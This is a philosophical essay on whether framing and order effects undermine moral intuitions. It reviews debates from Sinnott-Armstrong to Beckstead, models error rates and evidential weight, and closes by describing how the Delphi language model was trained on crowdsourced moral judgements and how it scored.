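Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) argues in *Framing Moral Intuitions* that framing effects give us reason to doubt moral intuitions in general. He is arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without being able to infer them from anything else. An intuitionist might say, for example, that anyone who thinks about torturing a child can simply see that it is wrong.

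In outline, the argument runs:

1. People's intuitions about a moral case vary with its wording or with the order of the cases, neither of which affects what is right.
2. Two conflicting answers to the same case cannot both be true.
3. So some of these intuitions are false, and people form them in an unreliable way.
4. Someone who ought to know this, and cannot tell which of their intuitions are false, needs further confirmation before relying on any of them.
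5. So moral intuitions do not justify moral beliefs unless the believer can also infer those beliefs from something else.

The conclusion is consistent with many moral beliefs being true. But many everyday moral beliefs would be unjustified, because few people could produce an inference to support them.

Framing effects are evidence that moral intuitions are unreliable only if the change in presentation is morally irrelevant, which is sometimes debatable. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) discusses an experiment in which 36% of philosophers said that "you" would be obliged to shoot one person to save several others, but only 9% said the same of a man called Jim. Readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and she argues that such facts could matter morally.

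The claim that conflicting answers can't both be true is safer. "Wrong when described as killing one" and "not wrong when described as saving five" contradict each other only if the description makes no moral difference, but nearly everyone accepts that how an act is described doesn't affect whether it is wrong.

Most of the dispute is about how many moral intuitions are false, because an error rate of one in a thousand would still mean that some are. Eyesight is also fallible, yet we are justified in trusting it. Sinnott-Armstrong holds that a belief is unjustified if its holder could reasonably put the chance of error as high as 45%, though he sets no exact cut-off.

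### How many judgements change

Demaree-Cotton points out that Sinnott-Armstrong appeals to the size of framing effects without calculating a probability of error. To estimate that probability, she takes the difference between the shares of people who give the same answer under each frame. If 90% call an act right under one frame and 20% do under the other, she infers that 70% would have changed their answer under the other frame.

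In an experiment she uses as an example, participants read about Nick, who sells a car and lies to the buyer about a defect. They rated how immoral the lie was if the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. By her method, order determined the answers of 22% of participants, and the other 78% would have answered the same way in either order.

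Across 30 significant framing effects, the share of unchanged judgements ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged about 80%. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80% is good enough for a belief to count as justified until someone finds a reason against it. She left out effects that weren't significant, and including them would have raised the average. She also left out the disease problem because it asks people what to choose rather than what is morally right. By her method, the original version of that problem would have scored only 50%.

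However, as McDonald and colleagues point out, the difference between two groups gives only a lower limit on the share of people whose answers change with the framing. In the car experiment, between 22% and 46% of people could have changed their answer, so at most 78% had stable answers.

The risk also depends on which answer a person gave. Of every 100 people who read about the friend first, 34 said that lying to the friend was no worse. Assuming nobody changes in the unexpected direction, 22 of those 34 (65%) would have said it was worse if the order had been reversed. Demaree-Cotton replies that outside the laboratory people seldom know which frame they are under, so the average is the right figure. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the frame, but philosophers who have read these experiments can sometimes work out which frame they are under.

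McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that framing effects would be a problem even if they changed only a minority of judgements. If framing changes 20% of judgements on average, everyone could be vulnerable a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people could be vulnerable all the time. Several frames may also act at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgement, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did. The same arithmetic applies to an argument built on three such intuitions.

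Researchers could find out how many judgements change by giving the same people many cases under both frames, and some cases twice under the same frame. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong followed their experiment on framing with a separate study of stability, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022).

### Stable judgements can be false

Even if 80% of judgements survive a change of frame, it doesn't follow that 80% are true, because people can be consistently wrong. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, notes that Demaree-Cotton moves from the first claim to the second in her conclusion.

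The two claims come apart in a simple model. Let s be the share of people whose answer depends on the frame, and w the share who give the wrong answer under both frames. If both frames are equally common, people whose answer changes are wrong half the time, so

error rate = s/2 + w

In the car experiment, with s at its minimum of 22%, framing accounts for errors in 11% of judgements. The total error rate depends on whether lying to a friend really is worse, which the experiment doesn't establish. If it is, w is 12% and the total is 23%, but if it isn't, w is 66% and the total is 77%.

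Framing alone could therefore produce a 45% error rate only if 90% of people changed their answers, and it could never produce a rate above 50%. This makes Sinnott-Armstrong's case harder to prove from framing effects alone. But it doesn't help his opponents much, because no framing experiment can measure w. In one study in Demaree-Cotton's table, 20% of the non-academics said that two people who do the same thing should receive different punishments if chance leads to different outcomes. The figure was the same in both orders, yet either the 20% or the 80% were wrong. Finding out which group was wrong would take an argument about moral luck rather than another framing experiment.

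### When the verdict holds but its strength changes

Framing might also matter when it leaves every verdict unchanged. Andow imagines two people, John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about improper claims and only mildly about helping, and Jane feels the reverse. They agree on both verdicts but would probably design different benefits systems. If their feelings differed in strength because of the order in which they considered the two questions, that order would have influenced their politics without changing either verdict.

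Andow argues that even a brief effect can have lasting consequences. Suppose a student's class on climate justice always comes straight after one on reproductive ethics, and this weakens the student's intuitions about what we owe to future generations. The student may dismiss some arguments too quickly and end up specialising in something else.

His evidence is weaker than his argument. The largest effects he cites come from an experiment with 25 people in each order, where order shifted average ratings by 0.74 to 0.95 standard deviations. But those averages combine changes in how strongly people held a verdict with changes in the verdict itself. In a case involving a trapdoor, the average moved by 1.12 points on a six-point scale, while the share who said the man shouldn't open it rose from 52% to 80%. If 28% of people had switched verdicts and moved four points each, they would account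 for the whole shift. To isolate changes in strength, researchers should have the same people rate cases under both frames, then look only at those whose verdict stayed the same.

Defenders of intuitions sometimes reply that strong intuitions resist framing, because people's answers are most stable on the cases they feel surest about. Andow points out that answers would show this pattern even if framing moved every rating equally. On a six-point scale, a one-point shift from 3 to 4 crosses the midpoint and changes the verdict, while a shift from 1 to 2 does not.

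As a remedy, he proposes that philosophers count verdicts and ignore their strength. When two intuitions conflict, they could survey other people or try to explain one of the intuitions away. He doubts that they could fully follow this advice, since they may not notice when an intuition's strength is influencing them.

### How a frame influences a judgement

Demaree-Cotton's calculation assumes that a belief is suspect if its holder would have believed otherwise under another frame. Demaree-Cotton later rejected this assumption in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*. Suppose an experimenter makes you angry before you read a story about an injustice. The anger makes you take the question seriously, and after careful thought you conclude that the main character acted wrongly. If the experimenter had cheered you up instead, you would have daydreamed and guessed that the act was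 fine. Your belief depends on an irrelevant mood, but you reached it by good reasoning, and that reasoning is no worse because you would have reasoned badly in another mood.

She adds that every moral belief depends on countless irrelevant facts, such as where the believer was born. So critics must show that a frame makes people reason badly, and a large effect isn't enough to show this. Kumar and May (2019) argue in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that sweeping attacks on moral beliefs face a related dilemma, because the irrelevant influence either isn't a main basis for the beliefs or doesn't make them unjustified.

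This is a fair criticism of the inference from effect size alone, but it means that whether the intuitions are unreliable depends on psychology that nobody has fully worked out. If the word "killed" draws attention to a victim whom readers had overlooked, its influence may be harmless or even helpful. If readers treat an unpleasant word as a sign of a wrong act, their reasoning is poor. Researchers could test this by reminding everyone of all the people affected and seeing whether the effect disappears. There is some evidence against simple oversight, since telling participants to reflect did not measurably protect them from framing effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment.

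### From dilemmas to moral beliefs in general

Most framing experiments use strange dilemmas about which people may have no firm opinion, but Sinnott-Armstrong draws a wider conclusion. According to the lecture slides *Framing Effects*, he holds that well-informed people can reasonably think that moral intuitions as a class have a high chance of being mistaken, and can then assume the same chance for any single intuition.

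Demaree-Cotton objects that framing effects in some cases need not make moral intuitions unreliable in general, just as people can misjudge very distant objects without having poor eyesight. Outside ethics, framing effects tend to shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake. The intuitionist Russ Shafer-Landau has insisted that no change of wording would alter his belief that torturing a child is wrong. Experiments on everyday questions, such as whether to break a promise to a friend, would show how far the effects extend.

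Suppose framing effects turned out to be small for intuitions of this kind. Sinnott-Armstrong could still say that the believer now has to infer that a particular intuition is safe from the finding that such intuitions are safe. Demaree-Cotton answers that removing a doubt about a belief is different from supporting it. If you see a red wall and then learn that the lights in the room are not red, you have lost a reason for doubt, but you still believe the wall is red because you can see it. This reply works only if moral intuitions have some support of their own, as eyesight is supposed to. Intuitionists think they do, and framing experiments can't settle whether they are right.

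### Order effects as learning

Order effects, unlike wording effects, can arise because people reasonably change their minds as they consider more cases. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley may realise that diverting the trolley also kills a person who was in no danger, and so judge it more harshly. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, call this an updating effect. It can appear when researchers record the answer to each case before showing the next one. A genuine ordering effect, in their terms, appears in answers that people give after seeing all the cases, when everyone has the same information.

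Most philosophical experiments record answers as participants work through the cases, so they can't separate learning from bias. Cases do sometimes teach people something. Horne and two colleagues reported in 2015 that a single counterexample, the case of a surgeon who could save several patients by killing one person, can produce a lasting change in people's moral beliefs. But people can draw the wrong lesson from a case, so a change in belief doesn't show that the new judgement is right.

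Schwitzgebel accepts the distinction but doubts that it explains his and Cushman's results. Their participants included professional philosophers, who had little to learn from a pair of trolley cases, and the philosophers who already knew the problem showed order effects as large as the others did. He also notes that he and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect after participants had seen both cases, so the shift they found in 2012 was a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. This second reply is weaker, because the 2015 experiment found almost no such shift. Learning from earlier cases can't explain the effect of wording on answers to the first disease or accident problem each person read, since nothing came before it.

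Researchers could help settle this by asking people who have judged both cases to rate them again, and then once more a week later. If the two groups' ratings converge, people were probably learning from the cases. If the ratings still differ, the order itself has influenced people's judgements.

### Whether the argument would discredit perception too

Horne and Livengood also warn that a general rule against trusting judgements that are sensitive to order would rule out far too much, because order also affects memory, testimony, careful reasoning and perception. They cite research showing order effects in taste tests and in judgements of how long something lasted. Schwitzgebel agrees that nobody should reject every source of belief that shows any order effect. He thinks whether to trust a source depends on how large and common the effects are.

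The philosopher Jonathan Weinberg gave a different answer in 2007, arguing that a fallible source deserves trust if its users can detect and correct its errors. A stick looks bent in water, but we can feel that it is straight, and optics explains the illusion. We also know that we see badly in the dark. Moral intuition has no separate sense to check it and no agreed theory of when it fails. However, Horne and Livengood quote a disclaimer in which Weinberg and two colleagues deny having offered "anything like a general proof of the unreliability of all intuitions".

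Moral intuition differs from perception, but less sharply than this suggests. People can check their moral judgements for consistency, and framing experiments have shown that the order of presentation affects judgements of the switch case more than judgements of the push. But these methods only detect unstable intuitions, so they would miss a false intuition that never changes.

One way to test Weinberg's view would be to see whether people can predict which of their own intuitions will shift. Some studies have found that people are more confident about cases on which answers are stable, so low confidence would give them a partial warning. But the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied seem to have had no such warning, since those who reported a stable opinion on the trolley problem were just as susceptible to order effects as the rest.

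### The expertise defence

Training did not measurably help philosophers with the trolley and disease problems. This counts against a reply philosophers might make, that most people's intuitions are unreliable but their own are better, much as a physicist reads an instrument better than a beginner. The comparison is also doubtful because a physicist can learn from mistakes by checking a reading against another instrument, while a philosopher who misjudges a trolley case gets no such correction.

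The philosopher Regina Rini questions what those experiments measured. If you asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to relieve distant poverty, he would remember his answer rather than consult his intuitions anew, because he has written about the question for decades. Philosophers whose answers to familiar cases changed with the order in which they saw them were evidently not recalling a settled view, perhaps because they had never formed one. If they don't rely on these intuitions in their work, the intuitions' instability does little damage to philosophy.

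Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran their 2015 experiment partly in response to this argument, which is why they asked participants whether their opinions were stable. Rini replies that the answers are hard to interpret, because few professionals like to call their own views unstable. Schwitzgebel himself guesses that people who have published several articles on trolley problems would not change their verdicts with the order of the cases.

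A better test would recruit philosophers who have defended a position in print by appealing to their intuition about a particular case, and ask them about that case in different contexts over several months. If their answers shifted, that would seriously weaken the expertise defence. But steady answers would not prove the defence right, because someone who has spent years defending a verdict has reasons to repeat it whether or not it is true. Steady answers from philosophers also would not support the moral beliefs of ordinary people, which Sinnott-Armstrong challenges too.

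### General duties and particular verdicts

Some intuitionists never claimed that verdicts on particular cases are reliable. The twentieth-century intuitionist W. D. Ross distinguished such verdicts from general duties, such as the duty to keep promises. These duties are pro tanto, meaning that each counts in favour of an act but other considerations can outweigh it. If I promised to meet you tomorrow, I have a moral reason to go, even if I ought to stay with an injured stranger instead. Ross held that we can know the general duties by understanding them, but that what we ought to do overall is not self-evident.

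Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, uses this distinction to defend intuitionism. On this view, the judgements that matter are those about which facts count for or against an act. In Andow's 2018 experiments, framing had little or no effect on most judgements of this kind, though order affected some. But a surprising number of people rejected statements that intuitionists consider self-evident. In one experiment, only 72% agreed that the death of an innocent bystander counts against pushing him.

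Dabbagh suspected that some participants had taken "counts against pushing him" to mean that pushing him would be wrong overall. He reran two of the experiments in their original form and with changes that made the question clearer. The clearer versions raised agreement to about 90%, roughly the share who correctly named the smallest of three people after reading that Peter is taller than Alex and Alex is taller than Max.

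High agreement is better evidence of stability than a small difference between groups. If 72% agree under each of two frames, up to 56% of people could still be changing their answers in opposite directions, compared with at most 20% if 90% agree under each. But as with particular verdicts, agreement doesn't guarantee truth. Ross once thought it self-evident that pleasure is intrinsically good, and later changed his mind.

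The reply also leaves Andow's worry about strength unanswered when considerations conflict. In the trolley cases, almost everyone can accept that saving five people counts in favour of acting and that killing one counts against it, but people disagree about which consideration is weightier. A further difficulty is that Ross thought people come to see that promise-keeping is right in general by first seeing that it is right in particular situations. If framing distorted judgements of those situations, it could affect which general duties people come to accept, although Ross would say that the duties no longer depend on the examples once we understand them.

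A harder test for intuitionists would be to ask people about disputed considerations, such as whether it matters that a death is a means to saving others rather than a side effect. If people's answers stayed the same across wordings and orders, the intuitionist reply would extend to disputed principles; otherwise, it would protect only claims that hardly anybody doubts.

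## Intuitive judgements as evidence for moral principles

Even if moral intuitions can't justify a belief by themselves, as Sinnott-Armstrong argues, they might still count as evidence for or against a principle. How much an intuition counts depends on how likely it is to be wrong, and on whether other intuitions would be wrong along with it.

### How a counterexample works

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average well-being. Beckstead (2013) discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Hell One, some people suffer greatly. Hell Two has the same people, suffering just as much, plus many others who suffer slightly less. If ten people have a well-being of −100 and ninety more join them at −90, the average rises from −100 to −91. Average utilitarianism therefore implies that Hell Two is better, which seems absurd.

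The argument's first premise is that if average utilitarianism is true, Hell Two is better. The second is that Hell Two is not better. Together they imply that average utilitarianism is false. Anyone can check the first premise with arithmetic, so the dispute is about the second. Most people accept the second premise simply because it seems true.

In *Thinking about Cases* (2001), Shelly Kagan distinguishes this kind of seeming from belief. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. Conversely, Kagan believes that Washington is the capital of the United States but has no intuition about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his earlier suggestion that some moral intuitions may be like optical illusions, which keep their appeal after we know better. A utilitarian can therefore admit that pushing a man in front of a trolley seems wrong and still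 believe that it is right. The intuition is a reason to believe that pushing him is wrong, but other reasons can outweigh it, and the fact that it persists after an argument against it is not a further reason.

Beckstead considers this a strong counterexample to average utilitarianism because people attracted to the view had mostly been thinking about people with good lives, for whom quality might matter more than numbers. They hadn't noticed what the view implied about bad lives. The case also appeals to people's firm belief that it is bad to add people whose lives are bad.

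### Rawls and reflective equilibrium

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls proposed a way to choose which judgements to use as evidence. He began with competent judges, people of at least normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, are willing to reconsider their opinions and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He defined competence without reference to the judges' conclusions, because he wanted to use those conclusions to test principles.

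Even a competent judge's verdict counts as evidence only under certain conditions. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from it, must have looked carefully into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must have decided similar cases the same way at other times. The judge also must not have reached the verdict by deliberately applying an ethical principle, since a principle would easily pass a test against verdicts it had produced. Finally, the case must involve an actual conflict of interests, which would exclude trolley problems and both versions of hell.

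The stability requirement is meant to remove judgements that change from day to day. Like a test-retest check, it would miss a framing effect if the judges always saw the cases in the same wording and order.

Rawls then looked for principles that would yield the same verdicts if somebody applied them deliberately. Fitting the verdicts was the first of four tests. Competent judges should also come to accept the principles after open discussion, and the principles should settle disputes and new cases in ways the judges find acceptable. The fourth test is whether a principle can change the judges' minds. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that person could not have changed by choosing differently. When told that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for such traits, many withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

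Rawls thought that whether a principle fits a judgement does not depend on what caused the judgement. But he hoped that when a principle overturned a judgement, someone could trace the judgement to a factual mistake or a narrow bias. The causes of a judgement therefore matter when deciding whether to reject the principle or the judgement.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the result of such mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium. Suppose somebody believes that people deserve whatever their talents earn them, but that nobody deserves an advantage for being born rich. If they notice that talent is also partly a matter of birth, they might give up the first belief, soften the second, or look for a difference between talent and inherited money. They must then check the new set of beliefs against other cases. *Why Health Is Not Special* (Hanson, 2002) quotes Rawls's advice to set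 aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain or lose.

A common objection is that beliefs can be consistent and still be false. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil replies that Rawls relies on judgements that competent judges share, and that any method must appeal to a moral consensus at some point. Rawls expected individual quirks to cancel out across many judges and cases. This deals well with quirks, but not with a bias that all the judges share.

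Rawls's better reply is that any judgement can be revised under the method. Norman Daniels developed this idea as wide reflective equilibrium, in which people also take account of background theories, including scientific ones. Someone who discovers that a shared judgement depends on the wording of a case can therefore give that judgement less weight, though the method includes no rule for deciding how much less.

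### Kamm's use of fine distinctions

Frances Kamm gives judgements about invented cases much more weight than Rawls did in 1951. Suppose the only way to stop a trolley from killing five people is to blow it up with a grenade, whose fragments will kill a bystander. The doctrine of double effect seems to allow this, since the bystander's death is a side effect of saving the five. Many people think this is wrong, though they would divert the trolley in the switch case. Kamm uses contrasts like this to look for a more exact principle, based on how the harm is related to the good the act achieves.

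Invented cases have an advantage over real ones because the philosopher can change one feature and keep everything else the same, as in a controlled experiment. Critics suspect that this method produces complicated rules that merely summarise one person's reactions. Kamm replies that a principle must both fit the cases and express something that matters morally, such as the respect we owe to people whom we may not use or harm for the benefit of others.

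That requirement rules out arbitrary principles, but an ingenious philosopher could probably justify many different rules by appealing to a respectable value. Kagan is struck by how easily people form strong intuitions about trolley cases they have never considered, and how sharply their reactions change when the details change slightly. He thinks this should puzzle even philosophers who regard moral claims as expressions of emotion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which people consider cases can affect their judgements, so a principle that relies on small differences between cases could owe its support to the order in which its author considered them.

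### Singer and suspect origins

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) argues that learning where common intuitions come from should make us less willing to reject a moral theory for contradicting them. Natural selection favours people who care for their relatives, return favours and punish cheats, and it explains why we love our children more than our cousins and our cousins more than strangers. If an intuition is merely a "biological residue of our evolutionary history", he sees no clear reason to let it guide us.

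Singer also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said it was wrong and mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm. When reminded that the story rules these out, many withdrew their reasons but kept their verdict. Singer concludes that intuition produced the verdict and the reasons came later.

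He applies the same approach to trolley problems. Our ancestors could kill each other by pushing and hitting, but not by operating a railway switch, so we may have inherited an aversion to the first kind of killing that the second doesn't trigger. Singer doesn't think it matters morally whether a way of killing is ancient or modern. He would therefore discount the intuition against pushing, and also a familiar objection to utilitarianism that relies on it. In a second paper from the same year, *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, he argues that reflective equilibrium is the wrong basis for testing moral theories.

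But every intuition has a cause, including the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. Singer can reply that evolution explains some intuitions better than others. He notes that caring about people merely because they belong to our species has no evolutionary advantage, so impartial concern for strangers is harder to dismiss as a product of natural selection. That concern could still have a cultural origin. Folke Tersman has pointed out that many of the general intuitions Singer wants to keep are part of a Christian heritage, and Singer treats that heritage as a reason to distrust some intuitions about abortion and euthanasia.

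Hanson, an economist, proposes two narrower grounds for distrusting an intuition. The first is that it arose by accident and could easily have been different. You would probably trust your moral intuitions less if you learned that somebody had given them to you at random as an experiment. The second is that the intuition secretly serves the person who has it or that person's group. For example, some slaveholders sincerely felt that they were protecting slaves from the burdens of freedom.

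By Hanson's first test, an intuition is more trustworthy if most intelligent social creatures would evolve it. The intuition that one should keep promises may be an example. But such creatures might all evolve it because it helps groups survive, whether or not it is true. Knowing an intuition's origin is most useful when there is also some reason to think that the intuition responds to a morally irrelevant feature, as Singer thinks the intuition against pushing does.

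### Kagan's demand for a reason to trust intuitions

Kagan asks for a positive reason to trust our intuitions about cases. We have good reason to think that sight is generally reliable about the things in front of us, and he wants some reason to think that whatever produces moral intuitions responds to moral facts. He doesn't insist that anyone find a moral sense organ.

Disagreement makes it harder to use moral intuitions as evidence. In ordinary colour blindness, one group fails to see differences that the other group sees. Kagan suggests that moral disagreement may be more like a world in which many groups each claim to see colours that others can't. One person's intuitions might respond to whether a death is a means to an end, and another's to whether the victim consented to the risk. Neither could then assume, without further argument, that the other was missing a real moral difference.

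Defenders of intuitions reply that perception can't meet the demand without some circularity either, since anyone who tests their eyesight has to use their senses to read the result. This reply has limited force, because we can check sight against touch and both against successful predictions. A better reply is that we also need intuitions to choose between principles. If we stopped trusting all judgements about cases, we would have to choose principles by how plausible they seem in the abstract, and Kagan's question applies just as much to those intuitions.

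### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

In *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), Herman Cappelen rejects an assumption of this debate, that contemporary analytic philosophers use intuitions as evidence for their theories. He calls this claim Centrality. Boghossian explains in *Philosophy without Intuitions?* that Cappelen is describing what philosophers do, and doesn't claim that intuitions are bad evidence or that they don't exist.

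Cappelen examines two arguments for Centrality. The first is that philosophers often call claims "intuitive", but he finds they don't use the word to name a source of evidence. The second is that famous thought experiments depend on intuitions. He looks in the original texts for judgements that come with a special feeling, that count as evidence without needing support, or that rest only on understanding the concepts. He finds little sign of them, even in Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on the trolley problem. He therefore argues in a later chapter that experimental philosophers have been attacking a straw man.

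Chalmers (2014), in *Intuitions in philosophy*, doubts that these three features capture what most philosophers mean by an intuition. Schwitzgebel uses a much broader definition in *Intuitions, Philosophy, and Experiment* (2012), counting any judgement that does not come from explicit, conscious reasoning. By that definition, a quick verdict on a trolley case is an intuition.

Cappelen is right that philosophers often give reasons for their verdicts, and that a critic should address those reasons. For example, somebody who denies that Hell Two is better can say that it adds ninety people's suffering and benefits nobody. But this argument relies on the judgement that more suffering makes things worse, and at some point there are no further reasons to give. Experiments on framing are also relevant whether or not we call these verdicts "intuitions". If philosophers' verdicts change with the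 order of the cases, that is a reason to doubt them.

### Fitting a curve to moral judgements

These positions differ partly over how much error to expect in our judgements. Hanson and Beckstead compare the problem to drawing a curve through noisy measurements. A complicated enough curve can pass through every point, but it will fit the errors as well as the underlying pattern, so it may predict new points worse than a straight line that misses some of the original ones. In ethics, the points are intuitions, the curves are sets of principles, and the noise is whatever makes intuitions differ from the moral truth.

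How far to trust the points depends on the noise. Suppose a principle like Kamm's and the simpler doctrine of double effect disagree about five cases, and all five judgements favour the more complicated principle. If each judgement has a 0.7 chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then the evidence favours the complicated principle by

(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

Now suppose that all five cases share a frame that could have pushed every judgement in the same direction. The judgements are then either all correct or all wrong, so the other four add no evidence to the first, and the odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

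| Chance that each judgement is right | Odds if errors are independent | Odds if all five are right or wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.6 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 69 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 59,049 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

Even a modest suspicion of a shared frame makes a large difference. If there is a 10% chance that the five judgements are right or wrong together, and a 90% chance that they are independent, the odds are

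(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7⁵) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 7 to 1

The drop from 69 is so large because five independent mistakes in a row have about a 0.2% chance, while a single shared mistake has a 30% chance.

The final verdict also depends on how plausible the principles were before anyone considered the cases. If the simpler principle started as a 10 to 1 favourite, five independent judgements would leave the complicated one ahead by about 7 to 1. Five judgements that are right or wrong together would leave the simpler one ahead by about 4 to 1, the same as a single judgement would. Inventing more variants of one case may therefore achieve very little.

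Beckstead makes the point with two compasses. The first has random errors that average out, so taking more readings gives a better idea of where north is. The second points, with some random variation, towards a single reading of the first, so taking more readings can't correct the error in that original reading. He thinks many moral errors are of the second kind. People in the past were confidently wrong about slaves, women and religious minorities, and considering similar cases would not have corrected them because the same prejudice affected every case.

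He concludes that a few counterexamples of one kind are weak evidence against a theory that otherwise does well, and that counterexamples of several kinds are much stronger evidence. If other evidence favours a theory over its rival by 20 to 1, an opposing intuition with a 0.6 chance of being right lowers the odds only to about 13 to 1. On this view, philosophers who reject a theory because of one vivid case make the same mistake as a scientist who rejects a good curve because it misses a few unreliable points.

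Beckstead argues that this method suits moral philosophy as well as science, even if moral philosophy doesn't depend on observation. Mathematics doesn't depend on observation, yet errors matter there in the same way. Suppose we want to know whether every differentiable function is continuous, but can only check functions one at a time with a method that sometimes fails. We should be less confident in the generalisation if the method fails often, and repeating the checks helps little if it always fails on the same kinds of function.

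A harder problem is that nobody knows the right numbers, and we can't get them from framing experiments. Beckstead accepts that philosophers can't yet do the full calculation and recommends using the idea informally. Hanson likewise says that expecting more error makes simple, general principles more attractive, and that this might, but needn't, lead all the way to a principle such as utilitarianism. He also suggests relying more on intuitions from areas where we expect fewer errors, then extending the resulting principles to the doubtful ones.

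### Whether a preference for simplicity is another intuition

The argument for simple principles seems to need the premise that moral truth is more likely to be simple than complicated. Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin have expressed doubts about simplicity as a standard in moral philosophy. Beckstead treats simplicity as one of the basic standards that people bring to the evidence, and doesn't try to refute these doubts. He says only that people who already value simplicity should give it more weight when they expect more error.

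Scientists have a reason beyond taste to prefer simple curves, because they can check whether a complicated curve fails on new measurements. Philosophers could similarly fit principles to people's judgements about half of a set of cases and use them to predict the judgements about the other half. Rawls compared his third test, whether a principle settles new cases acceptably, with an empirical theory's ability to predict unknown facts. But the principles would be tested against more judgements, perhaps with the same biases, so success would show only that the principles had captured a pattern in how people judge.

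Another argument for simplicity is that a simple principle may be the safest guide even if the moral truth is complicated, because we can't reliably use noisy judgements to identify which of many complicated principles is correct. This is a good reason to distrust intricate rules built on small differences between cases, but a weaker reason to believe that a simple principle is true. Someone who accepts the argument might reasonably stay undecided about which principle is true.

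We couldn't choose between moral principles on simplicity alone. "Do whatever is best for yourself" is at least as simple as "do whatever is best for everyone". Nearly everybody who prefers the second does so partly because it seems obvious to them that other people matter, which is a moral intuition.

### From what people judge to what is right

That 90% of people think an act is wrong doesn't entail that it is wrong. David Hume warned against this kind of inference, from an "is" to an "ought". An ordinary counterexample avoids the problem because its premise, that Hell Two is not better, is already a moral claim. But an argument that begins with a survey needs a further premise, that people's judgements on such questions tend to be right, just as a thermometer reading tells us the temperature only if the thermometer works. Kagan asks why we should accept that premise.

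On some accounts of morality, what is right depends on what people would prefer after full and informed reflection. People's judgements are then more direct evidence of what is right, because they are evidence of those preferences. But a judgement that changes with irrelevant wording would still be poor evidence, because we wouldn't know which version would survive reflection. Andow (2020), in *Intuitions about cases as evidence (for how we should think)*, suggests that philosophers who discuss cases may be trying to improve a concept, in which case their intuitions are evidence about what the improved concept has to do.

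Facts about how people judge also need moral premises to count against an intuition. Beckstead notes that calling a pattern of thought a bias partly means that people ought not to think that way. He describes an experiment in which people could support one of two programmes that would each provide clean water and save 4,500 refugees. They significantly preferred the programme in a camp of 11,000 to the one in a camp of 250,000, apparently because it saved a larger proportion of the camp.

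The experiment shows that proportions influenced people's judgements, but it can't show that proportions don't matter morally. Beckstead argues that they don't, because if they did, Oxfam could strengthen our duty to help refugees just by dividing a large camp into smaller ones. This persuasive argument works by describing a case and relying on the reader to find the implication absurd.

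## Models trained on moral judgements

Rawls looked for principles that would reproduce people's moral verdicts. Researchers can now train a machine-learning model on those verdicts instead. Framing may have influenced the verdicts, and even stable verdicts can be wrong, so the model can inherit both problems.

### Delphi's training and scores

The best-known example is Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* It takes a short description of an act and outputs a verdict. Its verdict on "ignoring a phone call from my friend" is that this is rude, but adding "with whom I just had a fight" changes the verdict to okay.

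Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets. The Delphi team's journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reports that these judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

The 1.7 million entries contain far fewer separate opinions. Jiang and colleagues expanded one dataset of 292,000 rules of thumb into about 1.45 million of the entries by turning statements into questions, adding context and reversing verdicts. For example, they used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to create a second entry, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no" as the correct answer. They also varied the grammar so that Delphi would treat "eating pizza" and "ate pizza" alike.

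| Test | Delphi | GPT-3, given 30 examples | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an act as good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Classify an act as bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a moral statement | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| People's grading of verdicts on acts | 91.2% | 83.9% | – |
| People's grading of replies to moral statements | 94.3% | 81.6% | – |

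Jiang and colleagues' headline accuracy of 92.8% is the average of Delphi's scores in the last two rows. For both rows, three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. This test is lenient, since someone might find both "it's rude" and "it's okay" plausible verdicts on leaving a party early. Delphi scored 80.4% on the strictest test, the three-way classification, though some of its errors there hardly matter. For example, it is unclear whether eating apples is good or merely discretionary.

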